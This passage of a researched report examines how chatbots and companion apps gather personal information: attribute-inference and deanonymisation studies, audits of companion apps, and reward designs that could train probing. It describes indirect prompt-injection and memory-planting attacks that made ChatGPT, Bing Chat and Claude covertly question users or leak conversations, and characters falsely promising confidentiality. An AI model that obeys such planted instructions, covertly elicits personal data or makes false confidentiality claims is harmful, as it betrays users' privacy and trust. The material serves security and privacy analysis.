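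Staab and colleagues then simulated a chatbot that acted as a friendly companion while secretly steering the conversation to find out the user's location, age and sex. After each message, it privately noted what it could infer, then chose a friendly reply that might bring out another clue. GPT-4 played both the chatbot and the users, who had instructions not to reveal these facts. Over 224 conversations, the chatbot inferred 59.2% of them correctly.

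That average includes some weak results. The chatbot guessed the user's sex correctly 67.9% of the time, when random guesses would be right about half the time. Its 60.3% accuracy on location is much more impressive because there are far more possible answers. Simulated users may drop more clues than real people, or more obvious ones, and GPT-4 is now a very old model. But the experiment shows how a chatbot can pursue a fact without ever asking for it. To learn where someone lives, for example, it could ask about her journey to work or what she does at weekends.

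### Putting a name to a transcript

A chatbot company often knows its users' names from their accounts. Identifying users from their remarks matters more when they signed up under a false name, or when someone buys or steals transcripts from which the company has removed the names.

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could identify people from their forum posts. They took 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. A model summarised each user's posts and removed names, links and other direct identifiers. An AI agent with web search then tried to identify the user. It named 226 of them correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, and declined to guess in nearly all the other cases. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

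People who link to their LinkedIn pages aren't trying hard to stay anonymous, so most anonymous users would be harder to name. The researchers also tried transcripts closer to chatbot conversations. These were interviews in which an AI asked scientists how they used AI, and Anthropic had published them after removing some identifying details. As far as the researchers could tell from checking by hand, the agent correctly named nine of 33 scientists who had discussed their past research and got two others wrong.

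Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, tested ordinary ChatGPT logs. They selected 30 conversations that touched on private matters, then masked the names, email addresses and file paths and gave all 30 to an agent together. The agent named one person correctly. The user's affiliation, rough location, role and research topic reduced the number of candidates, and the timing of events mentioned in the chats singled out the person. Ko and colleagues could confirm the name because the logs came from a research group with no more than 12 possible users. Most of the other conversations pointed only to a broad group of people.

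One success is weak evidence of how often this happens, but the case shows how clues add up across sessions. Ko and colleagues also explain why a chatbot log can reveal more than a search history. Someone who searches for "knee pain" reveals little, but if a chatbot asks how the injury happened, she may add when, where and during which sport.

For the newest large test, reported in *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) generated 822 artificial interviews about using AI at work, each based on the public web pages of a real person who had taken questions on Reddit. The five best of 15 model set-ups identified between 47.0% and 48.3% of these people. Three models could identify 15% to 28% without web search, using only what they had learned in training, so someone who wants to identify a user may not need to find the matching page.

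Masking names did little to prevent identification. Wen and Li used standard software to mask the names of people, places and organisations in 143 interviews that at least one model had already identified. At least one model could still identify 85.3% of them. The remaining clues were ordinary phrases, such as a job description combined with a project and a period of years.

These rates are far too high for the general public because everyone in the test had a public web presence, and the researchers had built the interviews from it. When they searched for the people behind all 1,250 of Anthropic's real interviews, they could verify only 43 matches, or 3.4%. They used a small model for that search, and a stronger one might find more. But someone whose job, hobbies and opinions appear nowhere online is still hard to identify, however much she tells a chatbot.

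The agents' mistakes can also hurt people. When a model missed the right name in the search results, it usually named the wrong person instead of giving up. Someone acting on that answer would attribute one user's debts or illness to a stranger.

### What a count of questions misses

The chatbot might not have asked the Lancaster woman for any personal facts during her month of conversations, but the record would still contain her town, employer, illness and partner's name. A reader could also guess her age, income and working hours, and perhaps where Marek's family comes from.

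Counting requests also gives every fact equal weight, even though how much a fact reveals depends on what is already in the record. On its own, "I work at the hospital" could describe many millions of people. If the record already contains a town, a sex and a date of birth, the same remark probably identifies one person.

Lermen and colleagues measured something similar with film discussions. They split each Reddit user's comments into two profiles, one from a large film forum and one from smaller ones, and tried to match the profiles using only the films people mentioned and their opinions of them. When the method was set so that 90% of its matches were correct, it correctly matched 3.1% of users who had mentioned one film in both profiles and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more films in both. A chatbot that asked its user every week what she had been watching would seem to be making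 small talk, and each answer alone would reveal almost nothing.

### Friends and relatives

Marek has never used the chatbot, but its record contains his first name, his birthday to within a few weeks and the fact that his partner has Crohn's disease. If the woman asks for advice after an argument, the record may soon include details about his temper or his debts.

Researchers call this interdependent privacy, because one person's privacy depends on what other people choose to share. *IDP-Bench* (2026) tests whether language models can protect personal information in such situations, and *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026) reviews how an assistant built for one user can affect other people.

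Marek is worse off in several respects than the woman, who gets better answers in return for her information and can delete an entry in her memory settings. He gets nothing in return, probably doesn't know the entry exists, and can't lie to the chatbot or change the subject.

Information about friends and relatives can come from several users. If Marek's sister and two of his colleagues use the same service, their occasional mentions of him could together describe his health, his marriage and his work. The service would have to recognise that "my brother" and "Marek from accounts" are the same man. Lermen and colleagues automated a similar kind of matching, although they matched accounts written by one person rather than remarks about one person by several others.

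The people around a user also help to identify her. When Lermen and colleagues removed identifying details from the Hacker News profiles in their study, they left in the names of people the user knew because they considered such names too broad to identify anyone alone. But these names can be very informative when combined with other details. A partner called Marek, for example, would distinguish a user from most other women who work at a hospital in Lancaster.

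## How can a trusted chatbot be turned against its user?

The Lancaster woman's record would interest people outside the company that holds it. They may be able to get it without breaking into the company's servers, by putting instructions where her chatbot will read them.

### What the model reads

When a user asks about a web page, email or file, the service adds its contents to the text the model reads, along with the system prompt, the conversation and any stored memories. The service can label the parts, but the model interprets them all as language, and nothing guarantees that it will treat a web page only as information. Indirect prompt injection can therefore work by hiding instructions in this material.

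Suppose the woman asks for a summary of an article about diet and Crohn's disease, and someone who may never have heard of her has hidden a command to AI systems in the page. Her message is innocent, so a filter that checks only what users type won't catch the command. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) adds that models often treat retrieved text as trustworthy because it arrives through the service's own system, and that one poisoned document can affect everyone whose question brings it up.

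The attacker still has to get the information out, usually by making the chatbot contact a server he controls or by persuading the user to follow a link. Companies have mostly responded to the attacks described below by blocking the routes by which information leaves, but attackers can often still manipulate the chatbot.

### A question about the weather

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for* and tested it on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, which ran on GPT-4 and could read the page open in the user's browser. They hid an instruction in a page telling the chatbot to find out the user's real name, then played the user themselves.

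In one session, the user asked about the next day's weather. The chatbot answered, then asked whether they had any plans. When they mentioned work, it asked what kind. When they said journalism, it asked what they wrote about and whether they used a pen name. After they gave a name, the chatbot used it when urging them to follow a link.

The hidden instruction for this session included a goal and a warning not to raise suspicion, but no topics or techniques. The chatbot moved the conversation from the weather to a pen name without being told how. If the user didn't give a name at first, it could ask again later. Greshake and colleagues were thinking of governments that want to identify journalists or whistleblowers and could plant instructions on pages such people are likely to visit.

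This shows that the attack was possible, but not how often it would have worked. The researchers knew what the chatbot was meant to do and had no reason to hold back. Bing Chat's 2023 model is also very old now.

In a separate test, Greshake and colleagues built a chatbot with a simple memory. An injected instruction made it talk like a pirate and save part of the attack to that memory. After a reset, it behaved normally until the user asked it to read the last conversation from memory, and then it talked like a pirate again. The researchers had shown that an injected chatbot could question its user and that an injection could outlast a session, but they didn't test a chatbot that kept questioning someone across sessions.

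### Leaks that outlast the conversation

In 2024, the security researcher Johann Rehberger found that an attacker could use a planted memory to spy on users of ChatGPT's Mac app. According to Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*, a user only had to open an untrusted website or document through the chatbot. Hidden instructions there wrote an entry into ChatGPT's memory, and from then on the app sent the attacker everything the user typed and every reply, including in new conversations.

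OpenAI took a long time to close the route by which attackers could extract users' data. Researchers reported it in April 2023, and OpenAI partly fixed it that December, but only in the web version. In May 2024 Rehberger reported that outsiders could plant false memories, and OpenAI closed the report because it considered the problem a matter of model safety rather than security. He sent a demonstration of the complete attack in June, and OpenAI fixed the Mac app in September. The fix stopped the data from leaving, but a website could still write to the chatbot's memory of a user.

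A similar attack worked a year later. Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes how an attacker could plant rules in ChatGPT's memory if the user shared one malicious file with it. One rule made ChatGPT leak information before answering each message. Another made it save any sensitive information the user shared, so it could keep a fuller record than it otherwise would. The security company reported the attack on 26 September 2025, and OpenAI fixed it on 16 December.

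Researchers have found leaks in Anthropic's Claude too. Rehberger reported one in 2025, which Anthropic first dismissed as a "model safety" issue and then accepted as a security flaw on 30 October, according to eSecurity Planet's *Hackers Turn Claude AI Into Data Thief With New Attack*. Oasis Security's *Claudy Day* describes an attack that needed no add-ons, because an injected instruction could make Claude summarise a user's past conversations into a profile. VPN Central's *Claude flaws could have exposed chat data* reported that Anthropic had fixed the injection flaw but was still working on other parts of the problem.

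*The Memory Heist* (Paul, 2026) describes another demonstration, from July 2026, in which Paul asked Claude to look at what seemed to be a coffee shop's website. By the time Claude replied, it had passed on his name, employer and home town from its stored knowledge of him, though the conversation looked ordinary. People often use their home town as the answer to a security question. According to Willison (2026), Anthropic has since closed the route, but paid no reward because it said it had already found the flaw.

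### What attackers can still do

Planting something in memory has become harder, at least in Claude. In Embrace The Red's *Breaking Opus 4.7 with ChatGPT (Hacking Claude's Memory)*, Rehberger gave Claude Opus 4.7, a 2026 model, a picture containing a puzzle and false facts about the user. Claude saved the false facts in five of ten attempts. It noticed something suspicious every time, even when it saved them. With so few attempts, the true rate could be from about 20% to 80%, and later models may do better.

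Rehberger found standing instructions harder to plant than facts. In its instructions for the memory tool, Anthropic tells Claude never to store commands word for word. That difficulty applies to gradual elicitation, because an attacker who wants a chatbot to keep asking questions has to plant something that works as an instruction. Anthropic closed this report as a safety issue as well.

A malicious instruction can last once it gets into memory. In an example from *MemoryDojo* (2026), a memory system called Letta stored a planted instruction in the first session and was still giving it to the agent before the twentieth, because it was in a part of memory that the agent always sees. In another system, a poisoned conversation came back through a harmless fact linked to it. *Bad Memory* (2026) tested four models and found that a model could refuse a malicious instruction but leave it in memory,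 where a later session or a weaker model might act on it.

Clearing the assistant's memory doesn't remove every planted instruction. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) points out that an instruction can also be stored in an email, document or calendar invitation and take effect whenever the assistant reads that item again. An instruction in the assistant's memory, such as Gemini's "saved information", can take effect whatever subject the user raises.

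OpenAI now offers Lockdown Mode, a ChatGPT setting that turns off live web access and several other features that could carry data to an attacker. OpenAI announced it for organisations in February and extended it to personal accounts in June, according to *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026). The setting doesn't keep injected instructions out of the conversation, and it leaves memory switched on, as SecurityBrief UK reported. In November, TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* reported that researchers had found a bypass, which OpenAI then patched.

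### Leaking what users say, or asking them for more

Nearly all these attacks leak information that the user would have given the chatbot anyway. A chatbot that asks for more is a different threat. A planted rule that copies out the Lancaster woman's messages doesn't change her conversations, so the attacker learns about her illness only because she needed advice about alcohol. But if the rule makes the chatbot ask about her family, the attacker may obtain facts she would never have mentioned.

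The evidence for leaks is strong. Several researchers have demonstrated them in ChatGPT and Claude, and the companies confirmed the flaws by fixing them. *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026) describes the same danger in AI agents, where a planted rule makes an agent leak personal information during a later, harmless task.

Essentially only one study, by Greshake and colleagues in 2023, has demonstrated a hijacked chatbot asking its user for more personal information, and researchers played the user. Later work has mostly studied other harms. *MemHarmBench* (2026), which tests instructions planted in one session and triggered in another, covers four kinds of harm to users: leaking sensitive information, manipulating transactions, manipulating preferences and corrupting safety advice. It doesn't cover questioning the user.

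Still, such questioning would probably work. In the King's College London trial, chatbots instructed to collect personal data got a lot of it from people who didn't know about the instructions. But those instructions came from the operator, and the system prompt repeated them in every session. A planted instruction would have to get into memory, keep influencing the model for weeks and compete with the operator's instructions. The attacker would also need a way to get the answers out of the system that kept working long enough to collect them. Researchers have shown each of these steps in some system, but apparently nobody has combined them in an experiment with real users.

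An attacker may rarely find it worthwhile to make a chatbot ask its user for personal information. After a year of use, the chatbot may already have stored the user's employer, illness and partner's name, and a single leak could expose them all without any questions that might make the user suspicious. Asking would be useful mainly for facts the chatbot hasn't stored, or when the user is new to the chatbot.

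No case of a hijacked chatbot covertly questioning real users seems to be publicly known. The best evidence of memory planting outside research concerns advertising. Microsoft (2026) looked at links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different attempts to influence the assistants' memories, from 31 companies. Many were behind buttons offering to summarise a page. Clicking one opened the user's assistant with a prefilled request that also told it to remember the company as a trusted source. All the companies were real businesses, and the attempts aimed to promote them rather than collect personal data. Microsoft counted attempts, so its figures don't show how many assistants stored the message.

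Covert questioning could also be going unnoticed. Someone examining network traffic might spot data going to an unfamiliar server, but a few extra questions from a chatbot would appear only in private transcripts, where they would look like friendliness. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's guidance describes prompt injection as "not currently a major risk" but warns that its impact could grow.

### Chatbots from strangers, under a familiar name

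An attacker can avoid most of these difficulties by publishing his own chatbot on a platform people trust. He writes the system prompt, so he doesn't need to get past a filter or corrupt the chatbot's memory. Besides OpenAI's store, Zhan and colleagues name Poe, FlowGPT and character.ai as places where outsiders can do this. The user may see a well-known brand and assume that the company made the chatbot, or at least checked it.

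On ChatGPT, these chatbots are called custom GPTs. Some have Actions, which connect them to outside services and can send information off OpenAI's servers. Each Action has a description of the data it needs, which the model fills in from the conversation. If the description lists an email address and the user hasn't given one, the chatbot may well ask for it. OpenAI warns users that it doesn't check the privacy practices of these services.

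In *An In-Depth Investigation of Data Collection in LLM App Ecosystems* (2024), Wu, Jaff and colleagues examined 119,274 custom GPTs and the 4,592 Actions they contained. One Action in five collected ten or more items of data. They also found that 9.1% of GPTs, presumably of those with Actions, included one that collected passwords, access tokens or other credentials, which OpenAI prohibited. Only 5.8% of Actions clearly disclosed all the data they collected, although nearly half disclosed more than half of it.

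These figures come from the Actions' descriptions in May 2024, not from real conversations. They show what data the services were set up to receive, and in many cases the services probably needed it. An access token, for instance, may simply let a chatbot log in to the user's calendar.

Wei, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy and Security Threat for OpenAI GPTs*, tried to separate necessary from unnecessary data collection. Of 1,568 custom GPTs with outside services, 738 (47%) passed on what users typed, but only eight collected personal data, such as email addresses, that they didn't need. The low count is only partly reassuring, because the test compared the data collected with the job described in the chatbot's instructions. A chatbot whose stated job was to get to know its user might have passed. A builder who receives everything users type also gets plenty of personal information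 without requesting any that the chatbot doesn't need.

Criminals have already used custom GPTs to exploit the ChatGPT name, though not to draw out personal information through conversation. *Hackers Use ChatGPT Custom GPTs in ClickFix Attacks* (Arghire, September 2026) reported that attackers were using them to impersonate real products. *A real ChatGPT page is being used to trick people* (Keverenge, 2026) described one on the real ChatGPT website, named "Plus 5.6" to sound like a new model. It sent people to a fake security check that tricked them into running a command that could install malware. The malware could read their files and use their webcam and microphone. The attackers needed users to trust the chatbot only long enough to follow a link, and could then take far more than most people would disclose in months of conversation.

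## Are ordinary companion apps built to draw out personal data?

The maker of a companion app runs the chatbot, stores the conversations and sells the relationship in which people confide, so it can get personal information without hijacking a chatbot or hiding behind a familiar name. Researchers who audited these apps found that many ask for sensitive facts at sign-up and a few offer rewards for them. There is much less evidence on whether the characters themselves press users for personal information, mainly because no auditor has talked to them for long.

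### Eleven romantic chatbots

In 2024 the Mozilla Foundation, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, reviewed 11 romantic chatbots for its guide to the privacy of consumer products. Its researchers read the privacy policies and terms, looked for published security information and tested the apps. All 11 got the guide's warning label, which put them among the worst products Mozilla had reviewed for privacy.

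Ten of the 11 also failed on how they use personal data. Mozilla summarised this by saying that 90% of the apps "may share or sell" it. That group includes companies that say they sell data, companies that share it for purposes such as targeted advertising, and companies whose policies were too vague to rule out either. The figure is a better measure of how few companies clearly promised not to share or sell data than of how many sell it.

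Mozilla also found that the maker of CrushOn.AI reserves the right to collect information about users' sexual health, prescribed medication and gender-affirming care. A lawyer might list these topics as a precaution because users are likely to bring them up, so their inclusion doesn't prove that the app's characters ask about them.

Mozilla described romantic chatbots as "built to ask you endless questions", but its overview doesn't include a count of those questions. Mozilla normally criticises a product for collecting more data than it needs to provide its service, but it couldn't say how much was too much when the service is intimacy. This problem affects every later audit. It also affects the definition of probing used here, which depends on what the user's purpose needs. For example, a user may have a very good reason to talk about her mother if she wants a friend, but not if she wants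 a bus timetable. Requests that an app makes outside the conversation, such as on a sign-up form, are easier to judge.

### Questions at sign-up and rewards for answers

Brigham and colleagues chose 30 of the 489 companion apps in their study to examine closely. They took the ten with the most reviews, ten at random from the rest of the top tenth, and ten at random from the remaining 90%. In December 2025 one researcher opened each app, created an account and a companion where possible, explored the menus, sent nine prepared messages and tried to delete everything. The team also read the policies it could find, including privacy policies for 27 of the apps.

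| What Brigham and colleagues found | Number of apps |
|---|---|
| Collected more than a name and age at sign-up | 23 |
| Asked for gender or pronouns | 16 |
| Asked which gender the user wanted as a companion | 7 |
| Asked about sexual or romantic interests | 7 |
| Stated in the privacy policy that they collect conversations | 19 |
| Stated that they use conversations or other user content to train AI | 9 |
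| Warned users in their policies about putting personal information in chats | 11 |

An app that offers a girlfriend or boyfriend needs to ask which the user wants, even though the answer may reveal the user's sexual orientation. The questions about interests are more intrusive. BALA AI's options included "secret affair" and "domination", and Emochi's included "Cousin" and "Boss". Users answer these questions within minutes of opening the app, before they have any relationship with a character, so the apps get some of their most sensitive facts without drawing them out gradually.

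Apple requires developers to declare in its App Store whether an app collects "sensitive info", a category that includes sexual orientation. Only one of the apps that asked about orientation or sexual interests declared that it collected sensitive info, so people who checked the store pages of the others before installing them would have had no warning.

A few apps also rewarded users for personal information. Linky AI gave users in-app currency to spend on extra features if they uploaded photos or gave their height, weight and occupation. PolyBuzz heavily discounted its currency for users who linked a credit card. These rewards are the clearest evidence that some companies set out to collect personal details, because a company wouldn't reward users for details it didn't want. The reason might still be fairly ordinary. Linky also lets human users message one another, so it could want their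 height and occupation for profiles like those on dating apps.

More of the apps rewarded time and activity than rewarded disclosure. Twelve had levels, which users often reached by interacting with a companion. Reaching a level could unlock features such as requesting photos. Anna AI Sweetheart gave users one "gem" for every five minutes in the app. Users can earn gems without revealing anything, but longer conversations give them more chances to mention something personal.

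The 11 warnings seem inconsistent with all this. Some applied only to users who didn't consent to the company processing their data. The maker of Tolan, which describes its characters as "friends", forbids users in its terms to submit anything that "contains personal data". Users who tell a Tolan about their worries have probably broken that rule. A company might write such a clause because it wants as little personal data as possible, or because it wants the data but also wants to be able to blame someone else if it leaks.

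Brigham and colleagues don't present their counts as representative of all companion apps. In their sample, 23 apps (77%) asked extra questions, but the share across the whole market could differ because two-thirds of the sample came from the most reviewed tenth of apps. Still, these popular apps are the ones most people use.

### The character's diary

*Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026), a study by a team at Trinity College Dublin, looked at fewer apps in more detail. It covered Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi, which had the most users among the apps that met its criteria. One researcher recorded three scripted sessions with each app, one at sign-up, one before paying for anything and one after subscribing. Two researchers separately reviewed each recording from the second and third sessions and marked every feature that might manipulate the user.

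They found 276 "dark patterns", designs that benefit the company at the user's expense by distorting the user's choices or the information they get. Typical examples were a large "subscribe" button beside a tiny X, and a feature that looked free until the user tried it. Most of these patterns were about money or keeping people in the app, so the total is a poor measure of how strongly the apps are designed to obtain personal information.

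The evidence on disclosure comes from a few individual observations. Replika's sign-up included a long survey about the user's desires and mental health. Linky suggested that the user switch off her VPN, which can hide her location. In Linky, Paradot and Replika, users could raise the level of their "relationship" with a character, which unlocked features such as more "intimacy".

Replika has a diary in which the character describes what it did and thought while the user was away. Some entries seemed to the researchers to steer users towards certain topics and encourage them to disclose more. If they were right, the diary gets users to share personal information by having the character share first, without asking them a question.

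Rauh and colleagues didn't test whether people disclose more after reading the diary. Replika's maker could easily find out by hiding the diary from half of its new users for a month and comparing what the two groups wrote. Outsiders can't run that experiment, and if the company has, the results don't seem to be public.

Much the same team went further in a policy briefing, the AI Accountability Lab's *AI Companions* (2026), arguing that a company's choice of design elements already known to be manipulative is a "sufficient indicator" that its designers intended, among other things, to elicit personal information. This doesn't follow from the study, because Rauh and colleagues defined a dark pattern by its effect "regardless of designer intent". A count of dark patterns therefore can't prove intent. A designer might add a diary because it makes the character seem alive, and keep it because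 subscriptions rise, without thinking about disclosure. The case for intent is stronger with Linky's payments for personal details, because the purpose of the reward is to get those details.

### What the policies allow

A company may also do more with a conversation than users can tell from its app. *The Governance of Intimacy* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared the privacy policies and terms of service of three Western romantic AI platforms (Replika, Nomi and Ani, a companion within Grok) and three Chinese ones (Maoxiang, Zhumengdao and Xingye). Two researchers coded all the documents for what the companies collect, why they collect it, and what rights they claim. Zhan also led the King's College London trial.

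They use "intimate-history assetization" to mean that companies treat the record of a relationship as business property. Nomi's terms, for example, let the company use what people write as part of the "financing, sale, [or] transfer" of the service. Replika's users keep the copyright in their messages but grant the company a "perpetual, irrevocable, and sublicensable" licence, so it can keep using the messages indefinitely and let others use them.

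All six companies also state that they may use what people write to train or improve their systems, and only three let users refuse. Grok users can opt out in the settings, Zhumengdao users have to contact the company, and Maoxiang users can do either. Zhan and colleagues argue that perpetual licences defeat the purpose of these opt-outs. That may be overstated, because a court could well give more weight to a specific promise not to train on someone's messages than to a general licence.

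Grok's terms also contradict its privacy policy by claiming a licence to share users' writing for "any purpose". Rauh and colleagues found the same phrase in Linky's and Nomi's documents and consider it a breach of European data protection law, which requires companies to name specific purposes. They compare the failings they found with those for which the Italian regulator fined Replika's maker.

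Broad clauses like these show what a company is allowed to do, which can be far more than it does. Lawyers often draft licences broadly so that a company won't need new permission for every new feature, and a service has to copy a message just to display it on a second device. The clauses are better evidence of incentives. A company that can train on intimate conversations, or include them in a sale, gains from each additional disclosure, even if nobody there has told a chatbot to ask for one.

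### "That's a promise"

Few users read these documents. Some ask the chatbot instead, and its answer can be wrong. The Consumer Federation of America (2025) and other organisations filed a complaint accusing Meta AI and Character.AI, where users can create and share characters, of hosting and promoting "therapist" characters that promised confidentiality. The Consumer Federation of America (2026) also reported on tests of five therapy chatbots on Character.AI. When asked, all five said the conversation was confidential. But according to Character.AI's own terms and privacy policy, the company collects conversations and may share data with third parties.

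These promises came up in bankruptcy court in October 2026, when Character.AI was trying to sell its assets, including user data. The US Trustee, part of the Justice Department, quoted several of the characters' replies. When asked whether it would share what the user was saying, one character replied, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me. That's a promise" (Bot Mutiny, *DOJ Trustee Office Says Privacy Ombudsman Is Needed Over Possible Sale*, 2026). In another reply, the chatbot called itself "a safe, confidential space" (Smalley, *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*, 2026). Character.AI told the court that its privacy policy permitted the sale.

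The filings and the press coverage may rest on the same few conversations, so counting them separately could overstate the evidence. The Trustee took the replies from a notice by state attorneys general. *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) reports that the "promise" came from tests by the Consumer Federation of America and the US PIRG Education Fund, another consumer group. Five false answers out of five are also consistent with a true rate as low as about 50%, though even that rate would be alarming for a service with about 12 million monthly users.

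Probably no one wrote these promises into the system. A language model continues a conversation plausibly, and a therapist who is asked about confidentiality would plausibly promise it. The model has learned what therapists say, and it can play the role without information about what Character.AI does with its transcripts.

Characters make other false claims that seem to come from the same process. In November 2026, Phillips, in *The Ticker Tape*, asked characters on several companion services whether they were human. A Character.AI version of Oscar Wilde claimed to feel pain, joy and a desire for better champagne. On Nastia, one character said it wasn't quite human, while another claimed to be "fully flesh and blood". Characters on the same service would presumably have agreed if the company had scripted their answers. Phillips's examples are few and don't concern confidentiality, but they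 fit the idea that a character says whatever suits its role.

Role-play helps explain why a character promises confidentiality, but it does less to excuse the company, because operators can give every character the same standing instructions. In HUSH-Bench, one sentence calling for restraint almost stopped models from raising sensitive subjects. A similar sentence might stop most false promises of confidentiality, and Character.AI could have tried one after the complaint of June 2025. The five later failures don't prove that the company ignored the warning, because it isn't clear whether the tests were run before or after that date.

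The company could also argue that its characters are fiction, so a promise from a doctor character binds nobody. In a lawsuit, the Kentucky Attorney General (2026) notes that the company marketed the product as harmless "interactive entertainment". But a person who asks whether the chatbot will share what she is saying is no longer asking about the story, because the information is about her and the company has it. Jones adds that Kentucky accuses the company of using children's emotional disclosures to improve its model while concealing this. That is an allegation, but the company's own documentation states that it trains on users' interactions.

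In the King's College London trial, the researchers instructed their reciprocal chatbot to promise confidentiality because they expected this to draw out personal information. A therapist character that makes the same promise without being instructed to may have the same effect, because the user can't tell an accidental promise from a deliberate one. That would fit the case of the woman who sent her AI partner a photograph after a similar assurance.

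### How training could teach a chatbot to probe

A companion app could also learn to probe for personal information by accident. Suppose a company trains its companion to give replies that keep users talking. If 50% of users answer an ordinary reply and 60% answer one that ends with a personal question, training will make the companion ask more personal questions. The engineers may have chosen to train on engagement to make conversations less dull, without ever discussing privacy.

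It isn't publicly known how often companion apps use such a measure. The companies behind nine of the apps examined by Brigham and colleagues state that they train on user content, but this doesn't show which behaviour the training rewards. The best evidence that a reward can lead a model to ask questions comes from the curiosity experiment by Wan and colleagues, in which a teacher model received extra reward for working out a simulated student's learning style.

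They started from a practical problem. A conventional reward arrives only at the end of a conversation, so the model gets little indication that an early question was useful. If most users are alike, it may also learn to treat everyone like the majority. They therefore added a bonus at every turn:

*r*ₜ = *R*ₜ + *γφ*(*b*ₜ₊₁) − *φ*(*b*ₜ)

Here *R*ₜ is the ordinary reward, *b*ₜ is the current estimate of what kind of person the user is, and *γ* is a number of at most 1 that makes later rewards count for less. *φ* scores how good the estimate is. In the simplest version, the score is the probability that the estimate assigns to the user's true type, minus the probability that a random guess would be right.

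Wan and colleagues cite a theorem that a bonus of this form doesn't change the best possible strategy. If so, the curiosity bonus would only help the model learn sooner which questions increase the ordinary reward, and a fully trained model would never ask a question just to earn the bonus.

The theorem offers limited protection because it assumes either that the conversation never ends or that *φ* returns to zero when it does. If *γ* is 1, the bonuses over a conversation that ends at turn *T* add up to *φ*(*b*_T) − *φ*(*b*₀). If *φ*(*b*_T) is set to zero, this total depends only on what the model knew at the start, so the model's questions don't affect it. Otherwise, the total is higher when the model ends the conversation knowing more about the user.

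Each bonus is the difference between one turn's estimate and the next, with no deduction at the end. A teacher whose estimate rises from 0.5 to 0.9 keeps the 0.4 gain, which Wan and colleagues multiplied by nine to balance it against the ordinary reward. The teacher was therefore rewarded for learning about the student even when this did not help the lesson. This may be part of why the simplest version did best on personalisation but did worse than the conventional teacher on conversation quality.

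One of the printed conversations suggests what a habit of asking might look like. The student mentions learning better through stories or games, the teacher then asks how the student usually likes to learn, and the student has to repeat the answer. One example is weak evidence, but a companion that asked about things its user had just told it would seem inattentive or nosy.

The effect also depends on what the bonus rewards. In one variant, the teacher earned the bonus for making the estimate more certain, whether or not it was right. That teacher tended to push every student towards hands-on activities, even one who had asked for stories, because a student who went along would be easy to classify. A companion trained this way might steer its user into a predictable role instead of learning what she is like.

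Wan and colleagues also built a fitness task in which an adviser talks to simulated people with 20 attributes, including age, occupation, socioeconomic status and physical limitations. Only five of the attributes affect which exercise plan is best, and the estimate covers only the best plan, so an adviser trained on the task would gain little by asking about the other 15. If a company instead rewarded its companion for learning any attribute, the companion would gain by asking about all 20, moving on to the next as soon as it had learned one. Over a long relationship this could look like drift, though nobody seems to have tested it.

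A developer could also train a model on conversations led by people who question others for a living. De Lima and Yang's *YIELD* provides such dialogues. They average 171 turns each (about 390,000 in total), compared with 13 to 20 in three widely used collections of conversations in which a system helps a user with a task. More than half (1,383) are oral histories, in which people talk at length about their lives.

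Their method gives each question credit for what the person reveals later as well as for the immediate answer. If *R*ₜ₊₁ is the value of the information in the answer to the question at turn *t*, the question's total credit is

*G*ₜ = *R*ₜ₊₁ + *γR*ₜ₊₂ + *γ*²*R*ₜ₊₃ + …

Suppose the answers to three consecutive questions score 0, 0 and 1 for the information they reveal, and the discount factor *γ* is 0.9. The first question gets a credit of 0.81, even though its own answer scored 0. A model trained this way can learn to make small talk when it leads to valuable information later. The formula isn't limited to one conversation, so an operator with months of transcripts could apply it across sessions.

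De Lima and Yang also propose ways to judge such agents. One is whether their questions resemble those of human interviewers in wording and length. Another, called progression, is whether the conversation moves forward. Training on the dialogues made several language models behave more like real interviewers, and human evaluators confirmed the improvement. These measures don't cover whether the person questioned would have wanted to answer, which matters less for an oral history than it would for a companion app. De Lima and Yang have publicly released the dialogues, software and trained model components, but there is no sign that a companion company has used them.

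### Must a companion know its user?

The companies have a good argument for collecting some of this information. Someone who tells a companion on Monday that her father has died will be hurt if it asks on Friday whether he is coming for Christmas. A character that knows nothing about her can offer only general sympathy. Even Mozilla's critical review accepts that collecting intimate information is the purpose of these products.

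Wan and colleagues make a similar case for chatbots in general. They argue that a teacher or health adviser often has to adapt to the person to be effective. They also suggest that encouraging people to share their ideas can make a conversation with no task more enjoyable. If they are right, a companion that never asked anything personal would be a worse product.

Replika denies that it uses conversations for advertising. Zhan and colleagues found that its privacy policy lists marketing among its purposes for using data, but both statements can be true, because a company can advertise using email addresses and records of app use without using conversations. According to the AI Accountability Lab, Replika also says it doesn't share the profiles it builds for advertising with third parties. The lab couldn't check from the documents whether any of the companies keep such promises. It did find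 that Replika's policy describes marketing in one place as something users consent to and in another as something they must opt out of.

The argument that a companion must know its user justifies some uses of the information better than others. The companion needs to know about the father's death to ask about the funeral, but it doesn't need a permanent licence to the message or the right to use it to train a model for other customers. According to the AI Accountability Lab, Replika treats AI training as necessary to fulfil its contract with the user. The lab disputes this, because training a general model isn't the same as personalising the service for the person who wrote the message. Training on everyone's conversations probably does improve each user's companion, as the company could argue, but a companion could still remember a user's father if her own conversations were left out.

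A companion app's questions may serve the user or collect data about her. If she mentioned a funeral and the app later asks how it went, it is using what she told it for her benefit. If it asks who her employer is while she is talking about her father, it may be changing the subject clumsily or filling a gap in a profile. It would take a long series of such questions to tell which.

### The first day and the hundredth

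No published audit has followed a companion app through a long relationship. Brigham and colleagues sent nine messages to each app. Rauh and colleagues sent a small number, then checked the apps again after 4 and 25 hours. According to the Trustee's filing, Character.AI's active users spend about two hours a day on the service, so an ordinary user probably sends more messages on the first evening than either team sent to any app.

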